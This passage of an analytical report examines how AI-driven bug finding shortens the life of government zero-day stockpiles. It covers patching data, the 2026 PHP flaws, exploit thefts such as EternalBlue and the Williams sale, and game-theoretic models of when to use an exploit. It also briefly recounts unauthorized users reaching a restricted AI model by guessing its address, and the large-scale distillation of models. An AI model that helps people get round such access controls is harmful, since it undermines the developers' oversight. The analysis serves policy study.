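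Mosk found that the Glasswing companies fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, and that Linux distributors still took a median of one day to ship a fix. These results seem to contradict Healey's findings on repair, but a flaw usually enters Mosk's data only after somebody has fixed it, so the slow cases are missing. Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in a month, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month. Most of the flaws they found were probably still unpatched, and a stockpile holder with the same flaws could keep using them.

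### Why the share of exploited flaws fell

Attackers were already using about 1.2% of the Glasswing companies' flaws when the companies disclosed them. After the launch, that share fell by about 70% relative to Chinese companies and, from a slightly higher starting point, by about 60% relative to the 26 large companies elsewhere. On its face, this looks like defenders finding flaws before attackers do.

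Much of the fall in the share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit comes from the rise in disclosures. At 29 flaws a month each, thirteen companies disclose 377, of which attackers were already using about four, or 1.1%. If disclosures rise by 119% to about 826 and attackers are still using four, the share falls by more than half, to 0.5%. Mosk's estimates are imprecise enough that this dilution could account for the whole change. He found no change in the number of exploited flaws, though his counts are too small to rule out a moderate rise or fall.

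He therefore does not claim that defenders pre-empted attacks by repairing flaws that attackers would otherwise have used. Pre-emption should reduce the number of zero-day attacks, but the drop might take time to appear, because attackers had probably developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September before the launch. With only about four cases a month, even a large drop would be hard to see in half a year. The way defenders find flaws also biases the share. Companies often discover a zero-day by detecting an attack, whereas a flaw found by searching code was, by definition, not discovered that way.

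Stockpile losses are also hard to measure, because Mosk's catalogues list only flaws that somebody caught attackers using. Once the maker repairs an unused flaw from an agency's stockpile, it looks like any other repaired flaw. Microsoft might have fixed fifty unused zero-days in a foreign agency's stockpile since April, and the count of exploited flaws would be the same.

### The PHP flaws, from August to October 2026

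PHP is the programming language behind WordPress and a large share of the world's websites. In October 2026 its developers fixed two flaws that let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

An outside security audit in 2024 had already identified the weakness behind one of the critical PHP bugs. The developers could not agree on a repair, because the options risked breaking existing websites or required changes to many extensions. They also knew of no way to use the weakness to run code remotely. The PHP Foundation said work on a fix "stall[ed] and restart[ed] repeatedly over months" (Greig 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). Strictly speaking, the weakness was not a zero-day, because the developers knew about it. But an agency that had worked out how to exploit it could still have used it, even though the underlying mistake was on the developers'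 list of problems.

In early August 2026, researchers at the security firm Calif used OpenAI's tools and their own expertise to find the flaws and build exploits. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* (2026), which relies on reporting by WIRED, reports that OpenAI and the security company Wiz later found them independently, also with AI. Wiz's Sagi Tzadik told WIRED that the older bug had gone unfixed because no attacker could use it, "at least, not a human one". Several teams thus found the same flaws within about two months. An official relying on the RAND and Herr estimates of rediscovery, 6% and 13%, would have had no reason to expect this.

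For about the next two months, defenders knew about the flaws while the public did not. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws* (2026), OpenAI worked with maintainers, hosting and security companies and several governments to prepare. An exploit held in secret would have kept working against every vulnerable site throughout that time. Unless the holder belonged to one of the informed governments, it would not have known that its exploit was about to expire. No public report shows anyone using the flaws in August or September, although a careful agency would have left little trace.

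The secret began to get out shortly before its planned end. Cloudflare saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement on 21 October, and switched on firewall protection about nine hours before it. Attackers may have learned of the flaws from the preparations, since so many organisations knew by then. The NSA told website operators to prepare for immediate updates and to take systems offline if they could not patch them promptly, according to The Indian Express' *PHP security alert* (2026). Britain took 32 government services offline, largely as a precaution, and *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) describes governments and companies doing the same worldwide.

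Once the patch was out, Cloudflare counted tens of thousands of attempted break-ins in 45 minutes and later millions. WIRED reported on 24 October that the PHP Foundation knew of none that had succeeded, but by 27 October CISA and outside researchers had confirmed some successful attacks (Jones, 2026, *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws*). Meanwhile, the developers had published an advisory for a related flaw that the new patch did not fix.

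Defenders got ahead of attackers at the big hosting companies, which had protection before the flaws became public, but they did less well elsewhere. Wiz traced the flaws back as far as PHP 5.4, released in 2012, while MeriTalk lists fixed releases only for versions 8.2 to 8.5. The owner of a site on an older version has to upgrade, which may break the site, or rely on a patch from someone else.

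### How long patching takes

Published patching times measure different stages, so they can look contradictory when they are not.

| What was measured | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws that a bug-buying programme reported to Glasswing companies, fixed within 90 days (before access) | 28% | Mosk |
| Linux distributors shipping a published fix for a Glasswing flaw | median of 1 day | Mosk |
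| Many organisations installing a patch for a critical flaw | 30 to 60 days | Bloomberg Opinion |
| Organisations patching vulnerabilities in general | 243 days on average | Healey |
| Flaws known to be under attack that companies fully fixed in a year | 26% | Bloomberg Opinion |
| Disclosure to the first confirmed attack | 3 hours, against 10 months five years ago | Healey |

The three-hour figure applies only to flaws that attackers want. Attackers had used about 0.2% of the flaws disclosed in the first half of 2026, according to a Google report cited by Bloomberg Opinion. Michael Daniel puts the historical rate at 5 or 6% in AFP's *Tech debt coming due* (2026), though his figure may count use over a longer period after disclosure. At either rate, attackers never use most published flaws, and an organisation that quickly patched only the few they do use would be fairly safe.

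Much of the delay comes from caution. Daniel told AFP that most businesses used to test a patch exhaustively because they would accept no risk of breaking anything, but no longer have time to. A manager might now weigh a 1% chance that the patch breaks something against an attack that could cost $50 million.

The average time to patch matters a great deal to a holder whose flaw has just become public. If organisations patched at a steady rate with a mean of 243 days, 69% would still be unpatched after three months and 22% after a year. With a mean of 45 days, 14% would be unpatched after three months and almost none after a year. In practice, some organisations patch within days and others never do, so the true curve probably falls faster at first and then flattens.

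### Where old flaws survive

The flat end of that curve consists largely of particular kinds of machine. Healey expects AI defences to miss industrial and infrastructure controls, medical devices and old hospital hardware, satellites, weapons systems, home routers and smart appliances. Many of these run for decades, and their operators put off updates that require a shutdown. Others, such as baby monitors, have owners who don't know that updates exist.

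Mosk's data offer some evidence of this. The exploited flaws in Chinese products were mostly in routers and cameras, which criminals assemble into large networks of infected devices. The first public evidence of an attack on these flaws came a median of 175 days after disclosure. For flaws in Glasswing companies' products, the median was the day of disclosure. Slow detection explains some of that gap, but the gap also means that a flaw in a cheap router can still be worth an attacker's time half a year after disclosure.

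Stockpiled vulnerabilities in abandoned software last longest, because no maker remains to fix them. In September 2025 Rob Joyce, the former White House official who published the VEP charter, warned that finding flaws with AI does nothing for software that nobody maintains. TechCentral.ie's *Former US cyber official says AI-powered vulnerability detection will make things worse* (2025) reports that he expects such software to become the biggest security risk.

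### Which stocks lose value and which last

Flaws in phones, browsers and cloud services should lose value fastest. The companies that make these products are rich, have the best AI models, and can send a repair to every user within days or install it on their own servers without asking anyone. These are also the flaws that exploit brokers pay millions for. Exploit chains that include them should lose value even faster, because repairing any one flaw can break the chain. Green's forecast fits this part of the stockpile best, and an agency that relies on these flaws will have to find replacements much faster or do without.

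Flaws in widely used open-source software last somewhat longer, because a small team of maintainers receives more reports than it can handle. The PHP case suggests the extra time is months rather than years once good models have searched the code.

Flaws in industrial equipment, routers and abandoned programs will probably remain exploitable for years, even after somebody publishes them, but they are much less likely to remain exclusive to the holder. Once a flaw in an unpatched router is public, the exploit still works, but any criminal who reads the advisory has the same access as the holder, so the strategic advantage is gone. Flaws in equipment so specialised that few people can obtain its software can stay both exploitable and secret, because nobody else may ever examine it, but each one gives access to only a few targets.

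A holder's nationality also matters as long as American companies decide who gets the strongest defensive tools. Mosk notes that Anthropic's restrictions work like an export control, leaving Chinese and Russian makers to search their code with weaker models. An American agency's flaws in Chinese-made routers should therefore stay unpatched longer than a Chinese agency's flaws in Windows, at least until Chinese models catch up. But many of those routers are in American homes, so the unpatched flaws would expose Americans too.

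## How stockpiled exploits are stolen, leaked and copied

An exploit can stop being secret because someone else rediscovers it through their own research or because the holder's copy gets out. In the Larkview example, thieves might break into the agency's server and copy the whole collection. The port authority's security staff, or a foreign service watching the port's network, might record the attack and rebuild the exploit from the recording. Or one of the agency's developers might sell a copy.

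Rediscovery figures such as RAND's 5.7% a year don't measure these losses. In the earlier invented example, secrecy was worthwhile only if the yearly risk was below 6%, so adding a 1% yearly chance of theft to RAND's figure would make it no longer worthwhile. Theft also tends to do more harm than rediscovery, because a thief gets a finished, tested exploit, while a rediscoverer still has to build one.

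### The Shadow Brokers and EternalBlue

In August 2016 the Shadow Brokers began publishing tools that they claimed to have taken from the Equation Group, security researchers' name for a highly skilled espionage team linked to the NSA. They first released samples and offered the rest to the highest bidder, according to *Buckeye*, a report by the security company Symantec. They published more over the following months, and on 14 April 2017 (CERT-EU, 2019) they released a large final batch. It included EternalBlue, an exploit that let an attacker break into Windows computers across a network.

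The NSA had used EternalBlue for years without telling Microsoft about the flaw, according to the phone-security firm iVerify (2026). After the theft, Microsoft received a warning, which press accounts credited to the NSA, and released a patch in March 2017. Microsoft had therefore fixed the flaws behind most of the leaked Windows exploits a month before the Shadow Brokers published them, as Security Affairs notes. The warning was probably the agency's best remaining option, but it meant giving up the exploit to stop strangers from using it.

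In May 2017, about a month after the final release, attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a worm that copied itself from computer to computer, locked files and demanded a ransom. NotPetya, another destructive attack, used the same exploit about six weeks later. Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026) attributes WannaCry to North Korea and links NotPetya to Russia. Both caused billions of dollars in damage, according to Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019). Later in 2017, criminals used EternalBlue to spread malware that targeted bank customers.

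WannaCry hit computers that lacked a patch Microsoft had released about two months earlier. If organisations patch at a steady rate, the speeds in the previous section imply that about a quarter of computers are still exposed after two months when the mean patching time is 45 days, and more than three quarters when it is 243 days. If the NSA had told Microsoft about the vulnerability three years earlier, only about 1% would still have been exposed, even at the slower rate. The real share would have been higher because some owners never patch, but most of WannaCry's victims would probably have escaped.

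NotPetya's losses are harder to divide between organisations that had patched most of their computers and those that had ignored the update. The malware also stole passwords and used them to reach other computers on the same network, including patched ones, so an organisation that had patched nearly everything could still lose most of its machines. The damage figure from Axios does not separate the two groups.

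### A Chinese group that had the tools first

Symantec found that a Chinese espionage group it calls Buckeye was using Equation Group tools on 31 March 2016, more than four months before the Shadow Brokers published anything. Buckeye attacked a target in Hong Kong and, an hour later, an educational institution in Belgium. It installed a version of DoublePulsar, a program that lets attackers back into a computer after the first break-in. The Shadow Brokers released an apparently older version in April 2017.

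Buckeye installed it by combining two Windows zero-days. Leaked NSA tools used only one of the two, which Microsoft patched in March 2017. Symantec reported the other to Microsoft in September 2018, and Microsoft patched it in March 2019, three years after the first known attack.

It is uncertain how Buckeye got the American tools. Symantec's technical report calls it "one possibility" that the group rebuilt them from captured network traffic, perhaps from an Equation Group attack on Buckeye itself. It considers a badly secured Equation Group server or a rogue insider less likely. The company's press statement, in Scoop's *Symantec Threat Intelligence*, is firmer, and describes the case as the first Symantec had seen of a group recovering unknown exploits used against it and then attacking others with them. The technical report is the better source because it gives the evidence and the alternatives.

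If Symantec's preferred explanation is right, a target can copy an exploit used against it. Dark Reading's *How a Chinese Nation-State Group Reverse-Engineered NSA Attack Tools* concludes that "attacks essentially teach the victims how to attack". Other attackers later reused code from Stuxnet in the same way.

When a target captures tools used against it, the holder usually loses less than in a break-in at its own archive, because the target sees only those tools. Buckeye never used FuzzBunch, the program the Equation Group used to manage its collection, and Symantec concluded that Buckeye had only a limited number of the group's tools. But the holder may not find out about a capture. The Shadow Brokers announced what they had, whereas Buckeye kept quiet, and the NSA could have gone on believing for a year that nobody else had the exploit. Had the agency known and warned Microsoft that spring,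 it would have been too late for the first victims in Hong Kong and Belgium, but Microsoft might have released a patch before Buckeye's next known attack, in Hong Kong that September.

Buckeye seemed to disappear in mid-2017, and American prosecutors charged three alleged members that November, but somebody was still using its exploit tool in September 2018. Symantec could not tell whether Buckeye had passed the tool on or had kept working under cover.

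### The executive who sold eight exploit components

Peter Williams's sale of exploits is the best-documented sale by an insider because he admitted it in court. Williams, an Australian, worked for his country's signals intelligence agency before joining a company that became part of Trenchant, the exploit-development arm of the American defence contractor L3Harris. Lawfare reports that he had become general manager by the time of his arrest.

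Williams, a former general manager at a US defense contractor, used his access to the company's secure network to steal eight exploit components from about 2022 to 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. The company meant to sell them only to the US government and select allies. Williams sold them to a Russian broker under written contracts that included regular payments for continued support. Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm said to have stolen and sold US cyber tools* (2026) reports that the US Treasury later identified the broker as Operation Zero and accused it of reselling the tools to "at least one unauthorized user". The support contracts matter because exploits need maintenance as software changes. An insider can sell that help along with the files, while a thief who only copies the files has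 to do without it.

In February 2026 a judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* gives the sale price as up to $4 million and the company's loss as $35 million. On average, each component sold for at most $500,000 and lost the company about $4.4 million. An exploit's open-market price therefore offers little protection against theft, because a disloyal employee didn't pay to develop it and can profit by selling it for much less. The $35 million also excludes harm to the company's government customers and to anyone the buyers attacked. Prosecutors believe that the buyers "likely used" the exploits against many victims, though their announcements identify none.

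One theft from a supplier can damage several holders at once, since Trenchant sold to more than one government. It also takes only one disloyal person, so the risk grows with the number of people who have access. If n people can each copy the collection, and each has the same independent chance q of doing so in a year, then

chance of at least one theft in a year = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If q is 1 in 2,000, an invented figure, the chance is about 2.5% for 50 people and 22% for 500. An agency can reduce the damage by showing each employee only a few exploits, but someone must manage the whole collection, and Williams ran the company. A holder with thousands of AI-found flaws would need many people to check, build and maintain exploits, unless its models did most of that work too.

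### Coruna, an exploit kit with three known users

Coruna is a kit for breaking into iPhones. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes 23 exploits that form five complete chains, which work on iOS versions released between 2019 and 2023. In February 2025, Google captured part of the kit when a surveillance company's customer used it against selected targets. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group hid it in Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China were using it on fake financial websites to steal cryptocurrency. iVerify estimated that the attack affected at least 42,000 devices, according to CyberScoop's *Possible U.S.-developed exploits linked to first known ‘mass’ iOS attack* (2026).

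iVerify suspects that the kit began as an American government tool. Its co-founder Rocky Cole pointed to fluent English comments and insider jokes in the code, and told reporters that an American origin was "a good bet, though certainly not a sure bet". Jokes in code are weak evidence, since a contractor in another English-speaking country could have written them.

Kaspersky (2026), a Russian security company, compared the code and concluded that the same author wrote the kernel exploits, which attack the core of the operating system, used in Coruna and in Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign that Kaspersky had discovered on its own employees' iPhones in 2023. The Russian government blamed the United States for that campaign, and the NSA declined to comment. Kaspersky has an interest as a victim, but other researchers can check its claim of shared authorship against the code, and it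 doesn't identify the author.

After Kaspersky's discovery, Apple patched four of the developers' zero-days. The developers kept the framework and later added at least two new kernel exploits, so losing individual flaws didn't end the programme. The spread of the kit may do more lasting damage, because Google warns that several groups now have advanced techniques they can combine with newly found flaws. AI search would make such flaws easier to find.

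Google doesn't know how the kit passed from one user to the next, but suspects a market in "second hand" exploits. Age may have made Coruna easier to resell. In January 2024, more than a year before Google first saw the kit in use, Apple fixed the browser flaw that opened the newest chain, so that chain worked only on phones whose owners had not updated. It was little use against a careful target, but still good enough for criminals who didn't mind which phones they broke into. The dates overlap with Williams's thefts, though the Justice Department has not specified which exploits he sold.

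### Stealing the model instead of the exploits

An AI system that finds flaws is also worth stealing. Its most valuable part is its weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Weights are harder to steal than exploits in some ways. An exploit can fit in an email attachment, but a large model's weights usually fill hundreds of gigabytes or more, so a company that watches its network has a better chance of noticing the transfer. The weights also never have to leave the data centre, whereas operators send exploits into other people's networks, where a group like Buckeye can capture them. A target that captures an exploit can't use it to recover the model that wrote it.

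A thief doesn't need the weights to benefit from a model, however.

| What the outsider obtains | What it provides | What the holder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits | Working attacks until users install patches | Warn the software makers, which ends its own use as well |
| Access to a restricted model | New flaws for as long as the access lasts | Cut off the access |
| A large number of the model's answers | Material for training an imitation | Block the accounts, but not recall the answers |
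| The weights | The whole model, permanently | Build a better model, or get the flaws repaired |

On the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a small group on a private Discord channel gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview by guessing its web address, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used information about Anthropic's earlier practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the group had used the model continuously since its release, but not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that the incident had affected its core systems.

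These people used the model without taking its weights, so Anthropic could cut off their access. But a hostile intelligence service with the same access could have spent those weeks collecting flaws, and it would have kept them after being cut off. The incident also suggests that restricting a model to trusted partners has the same weakness as restricting exploits to trusted staff, since every partner has its own employees and suppliers.

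Distillation is training one model to imitate another by using the other's answers. In September 2026 the NSA, FBI and CISA warned that six China-based companies had distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation should work less well against a model that its developer withholds from general release, because outsiders can collect few of its answers. The threat is greater once a company sells a model with similar skills to the public.

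A stolen model would probably do more damage than a stolen stockpile. A thief with only fifty exploits would lose some of them every year, but could keep replacing them with the model. Because two searches with the same model tend to find the same flaws, the thief could also rediscover much of the holder's collection without breaking into the place where it is stored. The holder's main protection would be the speed at which models improve. Within five months of Mythos Preview's announcement, OpenAI reported a much higher ExploitBench score for GPT-6 Astra, so a thief with a model from last spring might already have fallen behind.

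## When a holder should use a vulnerability and when it should wait

A secret flaw can lose its value even if its holder never uses it, because someone else may find, fix or steal it. Using the flaw adds another risk, since the target may notice the attack and alert the software's maker. The agency with the Larkview flaw therefore has to keep deciding whether the current target is worth the added risk.

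*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) turns the choice between using a vulnerability and waiting into a short calculation. It adapts Axelrod's earlier model of when to spring a surprise and compares the problem to running a double agent. The agent may be worth saving for an important deception, but the enemy may unmask him first.

### The rule

In the model, a flaw's persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work next year if the holder doesn't use it now, and its stealth, S, is the chance that it will still work next year if the holder does. The stakes, s, are what the holder would gain by using the flaw this year. The holder knows this year's stakes, but for future years it knows only how often each level tends to occur. The discount factor, w, reflects the lower worth of later gains, so w = 0.9 means that a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today. The flaw's value,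 V, is the total gain the holder can expect from it over its life.

If the holder uses the flaw now, it gets s plus whatever the flaw is still worth next year, which is wSV on average. If it waits, it gets wPV. Using the flaw is better when s + wSV is at least wPV, or

use the flaw if s ≥ wV(P − S)

P − S is how much using the flaw raises the chance of losing it. The rule compares today's gain with that increase multiplied by what the holder would lose.

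*Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* argues that a cyberweapon can work more than once, because the target must detect the attack, find the flaw behind it and produce a patch before the weapon stops working. Some writers assume it works only once, which would make its stealth (S) zero. Axelrod and Iliev cite an average duration of 312 days for zero-day attacks. If attacks end at a steady rate, that implies a stealth of about 0.31, though the average excludes attacks that nobody noticed.

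### An example with a die

Suppose a fair die roll sets the stakes each year. A 1 means a routine look at the port's cargo records, and a 6 means a war in which the port matters a great deal. Let w be 0.9 and S be 0.5.

The rule needs V, but V depends on how the holder behaves. The way out is to calculate V for every possible threshold, meaning the lowest roll at which the holder acts, and choose the threshold with the highest value. If p is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold, and G is the average stakes when they do, then

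V = pG ÷ [1 − wP + pw(P − S)]

For a threshold of 3 and P = 0.9, p is 4/6 and G is 4.5, so pG is 3. The denominator is (1 − 0.81) + (4/6 × 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.19 + 0.24 = 0.43. Dividing 3 by 0.43 gives 6.98.

| Holder acts on a roll of | V if P = 0.9 | V if P = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 6.36 | **6.36** |
| 2 or more | 6.80 | 6.23 |
| 3 or more | **6.98** | 5.77 |
| 4 or more | 6.76 | 4.95 |
| 5 or more | 5.91 | 3.74 |
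| 6 | 4.00 | 2.11 |

With P = 0.9, the rule gives 0.9 × 6.98 × 0.4 = 2.51, so the holder waits for a roll of at least 3. With P = 0.6, it gives 0.9 × 6.36 × 0.1 = 0.57, which is below the lowest roll, so the holder uses the flaw at once. The top row is the same in both columns because persistence doesn't affect a holder that never waits.

A holder wants a vulnerability to be both stealthy and persistent, but stealth favors using it while persistence favors waiting. Axelrod and Iliev held persistence (P) at 0.8 and found that raising stealth (S) from 0.1 to 0.7 lowered the best threshold for use from 3 to 1.

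### Four decisions in hindsight

Axelrod and Iliev applied the model to four past decisions, including the use of Stuxnet. They judged Stuxnet's persistence low because it relied on several zero-days at once, but its designers had taken great care to make it stealthy. The attackers also saw the stakes as high, and they seem to have used Stuxnet as soon as they could.

Iran's attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco reached 30,000 workstations, but the company noticed promptly and cleaned up within four days. A weapon with so little stealth would normally be worth saving. Axelrod and Iliev explain that Iran used it quickly because the stakes were high, since its leaders presumably wanted to show that they were not passive after Stuxnet.

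China's everyday espionage against American companies is more puzzling, because vigilant targets often caught it and little was at stake at the time. One possible explanation is that China expected its tools to stop working soon, or expected careless targets to miss them.

The fourth case was a trade embargo rather than a software attack. In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler, and China halted its exports of rare earths, which electronics makers need. China controlled 97% of world exports, and Japan released the captain within three days. But Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere, so China could not use the same threat again. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China should have saved such a durable and conspicuous weapon for a bigger dispute.

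These cases illustrate the theory better than they test it. Nobody outside the governments knew P, S or the stakes, so Axelrod and Iliev estimated them, partly from the decisions they were trying to explain. Almost any choice can look rational with estimates made this way. When one choice did not fit, they called it a mistake by China, though it could also be evidence against the model.

### When AI search shortens a flaw's life

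Axelrod and Iliev predicted that more searching would lower persistence, the chance that an unused flaw stays usable, and that holders would then use flaws sooner and at lower stakes. They were considering the market for zero-days, but searching with AI should have the same effect.

The 6.9-year average life that RAND reported corresponds to a persistence (P) of about 0.87 a year. In the die example, with S still at 0.5, the holder would wait for a 3 or higher. If the loss rate slightly more than doubled, as Mosk's disclosure figures suggested it might, P would be about 0.73 and the holder would act on a 2 or higher. If the loss rate tripled, P would be about 0.65 and the holder would act on any roll.

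A lower P also makes a holder much less likely to still have the flaw when it most needs it. If the holder saves the flaw for a 6, counting from next year, the chance that the flaw is still secret when the first 6 arrives is 60% if P is 0.9 and only 20% if P is 0.6.

When P is low, making the worst crises much larger gives the holder little more reason to wait. Suppose the die's numbers are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, so that the worst year matters far more than an ordinary one. With P = 0.9, the holder waits for 16 or more. With P = 0.6, it acts on everything except a 1, and the flaw is worth a quarter less than at P = 0.9.

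An early attack can still help in a later crisis if it leaves behind a hidden way back into the target's computers. The holder then has to keep that access hidden but no longer has to keep the flaw secret.

The holder has less reason to act early if AI reduces stealth as well. Defenders who search their code thoroughly may also watch their networks better, and a flaw that others find through their own research stops working whether or not the holder has used it. Suppose S is always half of P. When P falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the flaw's value falls by a quarter, from 6.52 to 4.87, but the threshold drops only from 3 to 2 because the holder gains less from acting as well as from waiting.

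After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the forum post *Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days* asked whether holders would rush to use their flaws before Project Glasswing's partners repaired them. The writer, who has no substantial background in cybersecurity, also gave reasons why holders might not. Models might miss flaws that the best human researchers find, and a high-value use might be worth waiting for despite the risk that the flaw is repaired first.

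The Cipher Brief's *Anthropic Mythos We've Opened Pandora's Box* gives the first doubt less weight and predicts that defenders will find and patch flaws that states have kept for years. But finding a flaw reduces its persistence only if somebody also repairs it. According to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* (2026), the new models have greatly increased discovery without speeding up repair. Flaws in slowly patched software may therefore persist long enough for their holders to wait.

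There is no clear evidence of a rush so far, though Mosk's counts of exploited flaws were too small to rule out a moderate one.

### Weapons that expire

Max Smeets, a scholar of cyber conflict, calls cyberweapons transitory because their ability to cause harm is temporary. The harm itself may last, since a wiped archive stays wiped after the software's maker patches the flaw that let the attacker in.

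Smeets argues that this makes cyberweapons different from other arms in kind as well as in degree. How quickly a weapon expires depends on the flaw, the route to the target, the payload, and the skills of the attacker and the defender. P therefore depends on the target as well as the flaw. The Larkview exploit might have a persistence of 0.5 against the port authority's office computers and 0.95 against the forgotten machine in the warehouse.

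Smeets identifies two opposing views of how expiry affects a holder's behaviour. Martin Libicki compares a cyberweapon to surprise, which is best saved for when it matters most. Andrew Krepinevich expects a holder to strike before it loses its advantage. Smeets credits Axelrod and Iliev with reconciling the two views, since in their model the choice between striking and waiting depends on the weapon and the stakes.

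Smeets also concludes that transitory weapons favour great powers and need a different pattern of funding from conventional arms. A state that must keep replacing its weapons probably needs a permanent staff to do it, and large states can afford one more easily. He suggests that expiry may help explain why states have used cyberweapons less than espionage tools.

He also proposes a different mathematical model, borrowed from finance, that treats a cyberweapon as an option its owner may exercise at any time. The option's value drifts unpredictably and sometimes falls sharply when somebody else uses the same weapon. This is more realistic than a constant P, because an official might learn in March that a rival has started searching the same program and have good reason to act in April.

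### When the holder can replace what it uses

Axelrod and Iliev treat a flaw as irreplaceable, but their rule extends easily to a holder that can always find another. If the holder can replace a lost flaw within a year at a cost of c, and c is lower than V, then losing it costs c instead of V:

use the flaw if s ≥ wc(P − S)

With P = 0.9, S = 0.5 and a replacement cost of 1 on the die's scale, the right-hand side is 0.36, so the holder acts on every roll, even though its flaw would probably have lasted for years. It has no need to hurry, because an unused flaw is also easy to replace if lost, but it has no reason to wait either. In a crisis it can rely on its supply of new flaws.

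*A Two-Period Game Theoretic Model of Zero-Day Attacks with Stockpiling* (2020) reaches a similar result with an attacker and a defender who each choose how much effort to spend. The attacker stockpiles only if making an exploit now costs no more than making one later, after adjusting the later cost for the delay and for any change in the exploit's value. Suppose an exploit costs $100,000 to make today, the discount factor is 0.9 and a stored exploit keeps 90% of its value. The attacker should store it only if making a new one next year will cost at least $123,000. If AI halves the cost by then, the attacker should store nothing.

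That conclusion is too strong for a crisis, because in the model the attacker can build new exploits immediately in the second period. A government that needs access by tomorrow night can't wait the 22 days that BUSBY's developers typically took to build one. AI shortens the work, but a small reserve would still be useful.

The main uncertainty is how cheap replacement will become. CIRSD's *The Invisible Costs of Cyber Weapons* points out that research and development makes up almost all of a cyberweapon's cost, but most of a tank's cost only in unusual cases. A factory can build another identical tank, but replacing a patched exploit requires a new invention, and AI makes that work cheaper. Joyce Cyber's *Mythos, Glasswing and the Vuln-pocalypse* (2026) claims that Mythos, with enough computing power, can find a way to exploit essentially everything it examines. In Anthropic's own results,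 however, the model had not managed to exploit Linux remotely after several thousand scans. A holder should assume that c, the replacement cost, is still high for a well-protected target.

### Retaliation and misjudged stakes

Axelrod and Iliev's calculation leaves out retaliation, which can be included by subtracting its expected harm from the gain each time the holder acts. If that harm is 2 on the die's scale, a holder with P = 0.6 no longer acts on every roll but waits for at least a 3, the same threshold as a holder with P = 0.9 who expects no retaliation. A government might therefore let a flaw expire because using it is too dangerous, even if the flaw will soon be lost. The effect is smaller for espionage, which the target may never trace.

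Holders may also misjudge the stakes. Axelrod and Iliev argue that Stuxnet's attackers may have given too little weight to the consequences if the code escaped, including the precedent it set for sabotaging industry. They also assume that this year's stakes don't help predict next year's, and set aside the case in which they do. Crises often build gradually, so a tense year makes a dangerous one more likely to follow. A holder that sees a crisis coming has more reason to wait than their model suggests.

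Whether an agency should use a flaw also depends on the others in its stockpile. An agency with several interchangeable flaws should act at lower stakes than an agency with only one. But if those flaws are all in the same component, an investigation of the first attack could expose the rest, so the agency should count the whole group as at risk.

### What changes when both sides can attack

In *Would a ‘Cyber Warrior’ Protect Us?*, Moore, Friedman and Procaccia had already modelled two states that must choose between protecting their own systems and exploiting the other's. They found that at least one state would prefer to exploit. Each state chooses only once, however, so the model leaves out how either would respond to the other's choice.

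*How Shall We Play a Game?* (Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2017) models players who act over many rounds without knowing whether the opponent has the flaw. A victim may capture an exploit and use it against the attacker, and a player can also build an exploit by studying the other's patch. Under these conditions, peace can be the best policy. In one example, player 1 gains 2 from each attack and player 2 gains 20, and player 2 has a 90% chance of capturing any exploit used against it. Both do best by disclosing the flaw and never attacking. Player 1 doesn't attack because player 2 could send the exploit back, and it discloses the flaw instead of storing it because player 2 might find it too.

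When Bao and colleagues removed the ability to reuse captured attacks, both players attacked as soon as they could. When they slowed player 2's patching from 10 rounds to 20, player 1 attacked. The peaceful result also depends on players needing 20 rounds to turn a patch into an exploit, by which time everyone has installed the patch. AI models that can write the exploit within hours undermine that condition, so disclosure is now a riskier way to disarm an opponent than the example suggests.

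In another example, the best strategy is to disclose the flaw, patch quickly and attack two rounds later, while the opponent is still patching. A holder that patches faster than its opponent can therefore give up secrecy and still keep some of its offensive advantage.

Bao and colleagues tested their strategy on data from DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge. The team that came third had attacked and patched immediately. In the simulation, the new strategy raised its score from 254,452 to 268,543, enough for second place. The simulation kept the other teams' behaviour fixed, though real opponents would have adapted.

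### When an AI developer controls both sides' tools

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) also considers the company that releases the AI model. An attacker must find a flaw and build an exploit, while a defender must find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, then wait for users to install it. The attacker gains the same amount from each attack on an unpatched system, so it has no reason to save a flaw for a crisis. This matches Axelrod and Iliev's result that constant stakes favour immediate and repeated use.

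Landolt and colleagues estimated each side's weekly chance of completing a step with successive models. Their figures imply that if both sides use Mythos Preview, the attacker has an exploit after about 7 weeks on average and the defender ships a patch after about 10. If the attacker has only the older Opus 4.6, it needs nearly 12 weeks on average, longer than the defender's 10, though either side can still finish first.

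In the simulations, attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34 on the study's scale when attackers and defenders moved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview at the same time. When defenders got the newest model before attackers, it fell to 0.26. For two flaws at once, the developer's best choice was to give defenders a 24-week head start.

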